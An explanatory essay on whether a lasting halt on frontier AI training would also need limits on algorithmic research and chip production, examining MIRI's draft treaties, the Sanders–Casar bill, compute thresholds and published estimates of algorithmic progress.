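# Whether a Lasting Halt on AI Development Must Also Limit Algorithmic Research and Chip Production

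## What would an AI halt stop, and what would it leave running?

An AI halt, or moratorium, is a binding national or international stop to training AI systems beyond a set level. Most people who want one fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want to keep companies and states from building it until somebody knows how to do so safely. People usually picture a halt as a ban on very large training runs, which would limit the computation that goes into a model but would not stop researchers from looking for better methods or factories from making chips. Supporters of a halt disagree about whether it could last while that work continued, which depends on how developers make a model.

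### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers expose a neural network (a mesh of simple processing units joined by adjustable numerical weights) to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on narrower material or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage needs a good deal of human labour but usually far less computing power than pre-training. Inference is running the finished model, which happens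 every time somebody asks it a question.

For about a decade, bigger training runs accounted for most of the gains in AI capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when a model is run. "Reasoning" systems, for instance, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computation per question and makes them much better at mathematics and programming. A cap on the size of training runs would not limit how long a model can work on a problem.

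Such a cap also does not prevent distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it does let developers with modest resources catch up.

### Why computing power is the usual object of control

Legislators could ban the dangerous capability itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks and impose prison terms of up to 20 years. But inspectors cannot test a system before it is built, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Most detailed designs for a halt therefore rely on something inspectors can count beforehand.

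The unit of that count is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication, and a training run's size is the total it uses. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt, have drafted a treaty that limits runs by this measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

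An Nvidia H100, the field's standard reference chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at about half its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them twelve days. The largest run in a list of key findings by the research group Epoch AI, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take 100,000 H100s two months.

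*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, and they are easier to govern for four reasons. A large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide, an owner or a government can keep people from using it, anyone with the specifications can work out its capacity, and very few firms can make the chips.

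The figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) support this. An H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three firms make most of the fast memory they use, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Epoch AI also calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

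Sastry and colleagues listed progress in algorithms and in hardware among the problems that could make hardware control ineffective, and they did not present such control as sufficient.

### Effective compute

The first of those problems has a simple formal statement:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations a training run performs. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from each operation, relative to a base year in which it equals 1. Effective compute is the number of operations developers would have needed to reach the same capability with the base year's methods.

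Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the capability it is meant to prevent would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The largest legal run is then too small by a factor of 100. If researchers make training twice as efficient, the same capability takes only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest legal run is too small by a factor of 50. After a hundredfold improvement, a developer could reach the capability without breaching the treaty.

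Conversely, if governments froze research but did not limit the size of training runs, developers could keep improving capabilities by using more hardware, as they have been doing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research because capabilities rise through both scale and better algorithms, so a limit on one lets progress continue through the other.

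The formula is a simplification. It treats algorithmic efficiency as one number, but a method may help a great deal with programming and hardly at all with something else, or may help only in very large models. The formula is also built around training, so it doesn't account well for gains from longer reasoning at the time of use. And it leaves out where new methods come from. Some need big experiments, which a cap on computing power might slow down, but others do not. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most leading models today, used about as much data and computing power as had been available before.

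### Three things a halt might limit

A cap on the size of training runs limits the physical compute used to train each model. Under a cap alone, companies could still sell access to their existing models, post-train them within the permitted amount, build better software around them and test new ideas in small experiments. Much of this is deliberate. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI, so their draft allows existing models to run, provided the halt comes before anyone has trained a system that is dangerous merely to run or that can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they argue, governments would also have to control inference, which would take far more invasive measures.

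A limit on research restrains algorithmic efficiency. It has to cover people, ideas and experiments that may need only a handful of chips, so the physical properties that make hardware easy to govern help little. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), distinguishes between stopping large runs and stopping research even when a single company pauses voluntarily. It describes one version in which the company stops all its frontier training runs, and another in which it also stops small-scale research aimed at greater capability. AI systems can also do the work of improving AI, which is called automated AI research. When the gains feed back into the next system, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A halt that leaves capable models running and doesn't limit research would therefore also allow those models to search for better algorithms.

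The remaining candidate for a limit is chip production. Such a limit would restrict how much physical compute exists in the world, whereas a training cap restricts how much one run may use. More chips do not make legal runs any larger, but they make illegal runs easier because there are more places where someone could secretly assemble a cluster. They also provide more capacity for running the models that remain legal. A production limit would have to count computing capacity instead of chips, since each generation of chips is more powerful than the last. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform at its peak. Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

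These limits can be used alone or together. The MIRI draft, for example, combines a training cap, restrictions on research, and tracking of existing and new chips.

### Existing chips and new ones

A government that wants to control hardware has to find the chips that already exist and, separately, deal with the ones that factories have yet to make. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Many were weaker than an H100, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

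Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of what existed at the end of the year had been added during it. If growth continued at that rate, the chips made in any given year would soon be a small share of the total, and one might conclude that a halt could exempt old chips and mainly restrict the factories.

Scher and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that safety depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The figures above support them. A thousand H100s, less than 0.01% of the chips in that stock, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Even a run the size of Grok 4's, at 100,000 H100s for two months, would occupy under 1% of the stock. If every factory stopped tomorrow, the world would still have enough hardware for a great many forbidden runs, at least until the chips wore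 out, which generally takes several years. Stopping production would keep the stock from growing and, over a long halt, let it shrink, so its value depends on how long the halt has to last.

### What it means for a halt to be durable

Here, a halt is durable if it still prevents the forbidden capability after five, ten or twenty years. Every country could obey a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for two decades, and the halt would still fail if the permitted runs became good enough to produce that capability.

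Scher and colleagues plan for a long halt because they think that aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue what people want) could take decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Someone who expected to need only two years would have much less reason to worry about research or chip production.

The earlier example shows why. It had a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a dangerous capability at 10²⁶, and we now assume that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. Doubling keeps the arithmetic simple, and it is slower than the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite.

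| Years into the halt | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute of the largest legal run | Physical FLOP needed for the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 32 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 10²³ |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ |

On these assumptions, the cap keeps legal training runs below the dangerous system's compute requirement for six and a half years. By the tenth year, a legal run has ten times the effective compute that the system requires, and by the twentieth, a single H100 could train it in little more than a day. Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. The last row is not a forecast, since twenty years of uninterrupted doubling is a strong assumption even if research continues at full pace, and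 a halt might itself slow research. The table does show that how long a training cap stays effective depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the halt would need to build the forbidden system. More chips and better methods shorten it. An overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a halt and allows a sudden jump in capability once the restrictions end.

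### The debate in late 2026

Halt advocates want limits that bind everyone, but the heads of the leading AI companies have asked for something milder. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day on the need to slow down. Martin also sees a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical. In a November sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",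 arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

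## What do the proposed agreements say about research and chips?

MIRI's technical governance team has published two draft agreements that would limit research as well as training. The first came out in September 2025 alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The second, by Scher and colleagues, came out in November 2025 and also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. Both have fifteen articles on the same subjects, and long stretches of the wording are identical, but the November draft puts different people in charge and restricts less research.

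### Who would run each agreement

MIRI produced the September draft after members of Congress and others asked what legislation would help. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI describes the text as a starting point and admits that its staff are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. The treaty itself, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, presents its numbers as best guesses and leaves many details to annexes that MIRI did not write out in full.

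The September draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the United Nations. Each member state would have one vote in the agency's conference. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats on its fifteen-member Executive Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members. Most council decisions would need a simple majority.

Scher and colleagues replaced this with a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Either can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the expert staff who set definitions and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

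That last advantage may not hold for research, where the rules would need to change most often. Under both drafts, the head of the technical staff can widen the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A majority of the council members voting could approve it under the September draft, while either the United States or China could veto the approval under the November draft. If somebody discovered a training method that works unusually well on older chips, and one of the two countries had far more of those chips, that country would have a reason to let the restriction lapse.

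Scher and colleagues group their agreement and Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* with plans to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it. They contrast these with plans to license AI development, to build advanced AI in one joint international project, or to race ahead while slowing opponents down. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal May 2026 guide to the November draft, sketches how it might develop. The United States and China would begin by tracking AI hardware and research within their own borders, then notify each other of major training runs and negotiate limits on training that each side could verify. Binding restrictions on research would come only in the final agreement.

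### The limits on training runs and chip clusters

The drafts set the same compute limits. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, leave runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, and require supervision for those in between. Further training of a model that existed when the agreement took effect counts as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. This limit is lower because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they can stop large modifications.

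The main ceiling on training compute was already below the frontier when MIRI proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a buffer against better algorithms. The technical staff could lower the limits later, which is similar to the falling ceilings that some advocates proposed in 2023. With the council's agreement, they could also exempt activities they consider safe, such as training systems for self-driving cars or medicine.

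The November draft requires much stricter supervision of the middle band than the September draft. Under the September draft, a government reports a planned run with its code and estimated size, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site, and both must approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical staff maintain.

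If a French university wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, its government would have to report the run and give the inspectors access to all the code and data. The university would then need signatures from both the United States and China. It could not use a training method that its researchers had invented the month before unless the technical staff had added it to the list.

The whitelist therefore restricts research, even though it sits among the rules on training. People can still invent new methods, but they can't try them in any run above 10²² FLOP. The whitelist also helps with enforcement, since Scher and colleagues would treat an unfamiliar method in somebody's code as evidence of restricted research.

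Both drafts require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Private companies could still own the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. The limit is twice the one that the book described as clearly safe, according to a footnote in the September draft. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work on a task together, or are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than a home internet line can carry.

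The cluster limit fits the training limits because sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore carry out a training run that requires supervision, but a run large enough to be banned would be impractical. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have to drop to eight chips, although small clusters are also the hardest to find. Under Article VI, inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the November draft of the article also allows the Executive Council to cap annual production.

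### Article VIII in September and in November

Article VIII contains the limits on research. In both drafts it defines a category called restricted research, but the definitions differ.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General test | Research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to carry out | Only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
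| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose systems that significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power needed |
| Decentralised training | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods optimised for consumer or other widely available hardware | Only methods that would allow superintelligence development outside monitored sites, or that aim to get around the training thresholds |
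| Other kinds of AI | All research on AI paradigms beyond machine learning | No separate item; the general test applies |
| Chip research | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components; designs for faster or more efficient AI chips | Same wording |
| Specific applications | No exemption in this article | Exempt, unless the work advances general capabilities toward superintelligence |

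The September wording on training methods is very broad. It covers model architectures, the choice and generation of training data, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights, and all post-training. It leaves out only techniques that do not change the weights, such as writing better prompts. It also sets no minimum size for an improvement, so a graduate student who found a training method that made frontier models 5% cheaper to run would have been doing restricted research. Under the November wording, the student's work would probably not be restricted, because a saving of 5% is not dramatic.

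Read literally, though, the November clause's narrower wording could allow much of the steady progress it is supposed to stop. Twenty separate improvements of less than 6% each would compound to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, but no single one would be significant or dramatic.

The drafters evidently want more than that. Their commentary on the article calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including work on better algorithms for inference. When they announced the report, Scher and colleagues wrote that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities". On that reading, the November draft would restrict people who work on general-purpose AI almost as much as the September one. On the literal reading, its effect depends largely on the whitelist, which would keep unapproved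 methods out of supervised training runs but would not affect small experiments. Governments negotiating a real treaty would have to choose between these readings.

The September draft would restrict all research on AI paradigms beyond machine learning, including the hand-written logical systems that dominated the field decades ago and that few people now expect to lead to superintelligence. The November draft would restrict such work only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and the commentary mentions brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms as possible later additions. This change spares a good deal of harmless research, but officials would have to recognise a dangerous paradigm before it had produced anything impressive.

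The November exemption for specific applications includes medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. It will be difficult to apply to methods that are useful for both specific applications and general-purpose models. A technique for learning from very few examples might help a hospital whose patients have a rare disease and also help train a general-purpose model. The exemption would protect the hospital's researchers only if the technique did not advance general capabilities toward superintelligence.

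The items on chips did not change. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on chip manufacturing because monitoring is feasible only while a few highly specialised plants make the chips, and a simpler process might let others make them in secret. They are also concerned about better chip designs because a more efficient data centre uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Neither item limits how many chips anyone makes, so a factory could keep making today's chips indefinitely as long as inspectors could track them.

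### What would happen to restricted research

In both drafts, a Research Controls division with a representative from every member state classifies each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers may continue controlled work as long as their government monitors it and makes it available to the division for review. Neither draft specifies which of the listed activities belong in which class. The division could ban everything on the September list, or ban a small part and classify the rest as controlled, so the burden on researchers would depend heavily on its decisions.

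Both drafts set the same rules for banned research. Governments must not conduct it or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. They also must not assist it, which rules out funding, hosting, supervising, publishing or teaching it. A university lecture on a banned training method would therefore break the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long because companies can divide their work between countries. A firm in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and the list is meant to make each of the three governments clearly responsible for stopping its part. Under Article IX, governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

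The September draft lists violations of Article VIII among the grounds for "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, other members may respond with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The definitions in both drafts presume that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development above the training limits is trying to build superintelligence, but they do not presume this of people who break only the research rules. A government that wanted to attack a foreign laboratory over its research would therefore have to show that the laboratory was trying to build superintelligence.

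### Why MIRI wants to restrict research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they present it as a practical necessity and give several reasons why limits on computing power would not be enough.

The most predictable danger is steady improvement in algorithms. At the threefold yearly rate, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would need to look for fewer than two after two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a single ordinary PC could match the original cluster in roughly three and a half to five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

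Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the invention of the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. Governments would have time to notice that steady improvement was weakening the agreement and to tighten it, but a jump might give them almost none. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about a discovery that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning (post-training on a narrow set of examples), because a developer could then get large gains from an existing model. The risk of a jump matters even for a halt of only a year or two, when steady improvement would be a smaller problem.

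Finally, researchers might succeed with something other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI is based. Scher and colleagues expect other paradigms to need far less computing power. If so, a successful one could fall below every threshold in the agreement. This is the most speculative of their reasons. As evidence that large improvements are possible in general, they point out that current AI systems need far more data than humans do to learn the same things. This suggests that better methods exist, but we can't tell from it whether a small group working in secret would find them in five years or in fifty.

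They hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI, but accept that the effect within AI may have to be broad.

All of this assumes that people still do most AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote in their commentary that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Their agreement therefore lets these models keep running.

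By November 2026 the judgement looked out of date. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Article VIII would still apply, since it restricts research whether people or AI systems carry it out. But the checks in Article IX consist largely of interviewing and tracking people, and Scher and colleagues themselves consider it much harder to verify that a running model is not doing forbidden research than to verify that nobody is training a new one.

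### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, directly addresses automated research. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

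The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. According to Reason, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, and the ban on deployment would include use inside the company that built the system.

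The precursor rule restricts AI systems that can do research, whereas Article VIII of MIRI's drafts restricts research topics, whether a person or a machine is working on them. Devising a better training algorithm on paper would not break the precursor rule, because it doesn't involve building or using a system with a banned characteristic, although the pause on advanced development might prevent companies from using the algorithm. The bill would therefore slow algorithmic progress to the extent that AI systems are responsible for it, and METR's estimate suggests that their share is no longer small.

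The bill is stricter than either MIRI draft in one respect. MIRI would let people keep using existing models under supervision. Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors have described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the text and is not defined.

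A definition of recursive self-improvement may become important, because Casar has since called for a separate "skinny bill" against it. He thinks this bill could attract some Republican support in the next Congress. Employees of several AI companies, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have endorsed the larger bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

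The sponsors have been less specific about chips. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that preceded the bill, lists export controls among the policies the United States would use to prevent superintelligence elsewhere in the world. Export controls affect which countries can buy chips but do not directly limit how many chips factories make.

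Sanders has also proposed limiting where companies can install chips. In a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee in March, he called for a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would slow the growth of computing power in the United States and might reduce demand for chips, but manufacturers could still sell to customers in other countries, subject to export controls.

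## How fast would a training limit weaken if algorithms kept improving?

MIRI's case for restricting research depends heavily on the estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the true factor is closer to 1.5, a limit on training could remain effective for about a decade without any restriction on research. If it is closer to 20, the limit would lose most of its effect in a year or two. Researchers have published estimates near both ends of that range, partly because they disagree and partly because they are measuring different things.

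### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines it as the FLOP an old training method needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the FLOP a new method needs to reach the same level. A new method that needs a third as many operations has a gain of 3.

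The cleanest way to find this ratio is to train models with both methods. That costs a great deal at the scale of modern models, so most researchers work backwards from models that other people have already built. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older research collection. Leaving aside a constant for the error that no model can remove, they started from this equation:

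prediction error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of text in its training data, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the evidence. Bigger models and more data both reduce the error. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2023 model is treated as larger and trained on more text than a 2013 model with the same actual N and D. The growth rates that fit the evidence best show how quickly methods improved.

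Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is almost a threefold fall each year. They also estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 7. They looked only at pre-training, so their halving time leaves out gains from anything developers do to a model afterwards.

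Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since criticised it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He points out that the equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given moment, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. Updated data also widened the 95% interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

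### Why the newer estimates are so far apart

Ho's best guess is now about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. This estimate is higher than the old one partly because it includes post-training. It also counts improvements in both training data and algorithms. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy. Companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and popular tests become too easy within a few years, which makes long trends hard to follow.

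Estimates of how much algorithms contribute also depend on the performance threshold used. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a demanding threshold makes algorithms look responsible for almost all of the improvement, because an early model might have needed almost unlimited computation to reach it. An easy threshold makes their contribution look much smaller.

The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's November draft. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better methods. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation other developers need to reach an existing capability falls. The catch-up rate is often the relevant one for a treaty that aims to keep a known capability out of reach.

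Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and grouped them by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher identified the models that had set a new low for training compute and drew a line through them. Training compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average of all the lines. Taking other evidence into account, Scher puts the rate at about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

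Some of these lines are based on very few models. The computation needed to reach one score apparently fell 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI reached it first with Grok 3, a very large training run, and Anthropic reached it about a week later, apparently using far less computation. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week. After a critic objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and another expensive model, which lowered the average to 44× a year and left the median at 16×. The median is therefore safer to use, although newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them for popular benchmarks.

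A simpler comparison supports a high rate of algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. Its training took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just below MIRI's proposed ceiling. But the newer model generates long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to use, which offsets some of the saving in training.

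The lowest estimates come from researchers who trained the models themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured, they could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain in small models between 2012 and 2023. The rate estimated by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

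Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of computation they take as typical for training a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

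Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment on more recent methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model design and a public collection of training text, then trained the designs on the different collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the oldest design and data to the newest cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year.

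### How long a hundredfold gap would last

Suppose that a capability needs R times more computing power than somebody can use, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The gap closes after this many years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

years = ln R / ln g

A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the level at which MIRI's ban begins, would need only 10²² FLOP after a hundredfold improvement in algorithms. A developer could then reach it with an unsupervised run. That improvement would take about 11 years at 1.5× a year, 4.2 years at 3× and 2 years at 10×.

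| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training in very small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to larger runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | about 4 |
| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10 (2 to 50) | 2 (1.2 to 6.6) |
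| Scher | Catching up with an existing capability | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

After a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, a project that would have occupied the largest legal undeclared cluster, sixteen H100s, for two years would take a week. The limit would start to weaken long before then. Running the same cluster for six months would provide about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of the original requirement. If algorithms improved 3× a year, they would close that gap in 15 months. Such a run would break the rules on supervision, but inspectors would have to find the cluster to enforce them.

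These calculations hold hardware fixed, and better chips would shorten every period. They also assume a capability that needs exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody knows how much a dangerous system would need. If it needed as much as Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could train it within the legal ceiling after 5.7 years if algorithms improved 3× a year, or 2.7 years at 10×. The wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the compute needed and the ceiling, so an error in that ratio matters less than an error in the rate of improvement. A ratio ten times larger adds only about two years at 3×, and one year at 10×.

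Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett cites rates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year. At these rates, a training limit would fail within months only if the dangerous capability lies just beyond the legal limit, or if the rate is near the top of that range. But governments could not safely wait to find out whether either is true, because an improvement is almost impossible to undo once people know how it works.

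### Would progress continue at the same rate during a halt?

All of these rates come from a period when companies were making their training runs several times larger every year. A halt would end that growth, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress would end with it. If a developer had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only trained bigger models, its methods would seem to improve every year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

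*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if developers have enough training compute to use it. In that case, a cap on training runs would also limit the value of new algorithms, even if AI systems produced a great many of them.

The evidence for this is too weak to base a treaty on. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million weights, so they had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to reach the scale of a 2023 model. They left out post-training and did no experiments on training data.

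Recent history also suggests that progress can continue without larger pre-training runs. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from post-training and from putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. This is about as close as anyone has come to testing a cap on pre-training. MIRI's drafts would be stricter, because they would cap post-training too, whereas OpenAI could expand reinforcement learning as much as it liked.

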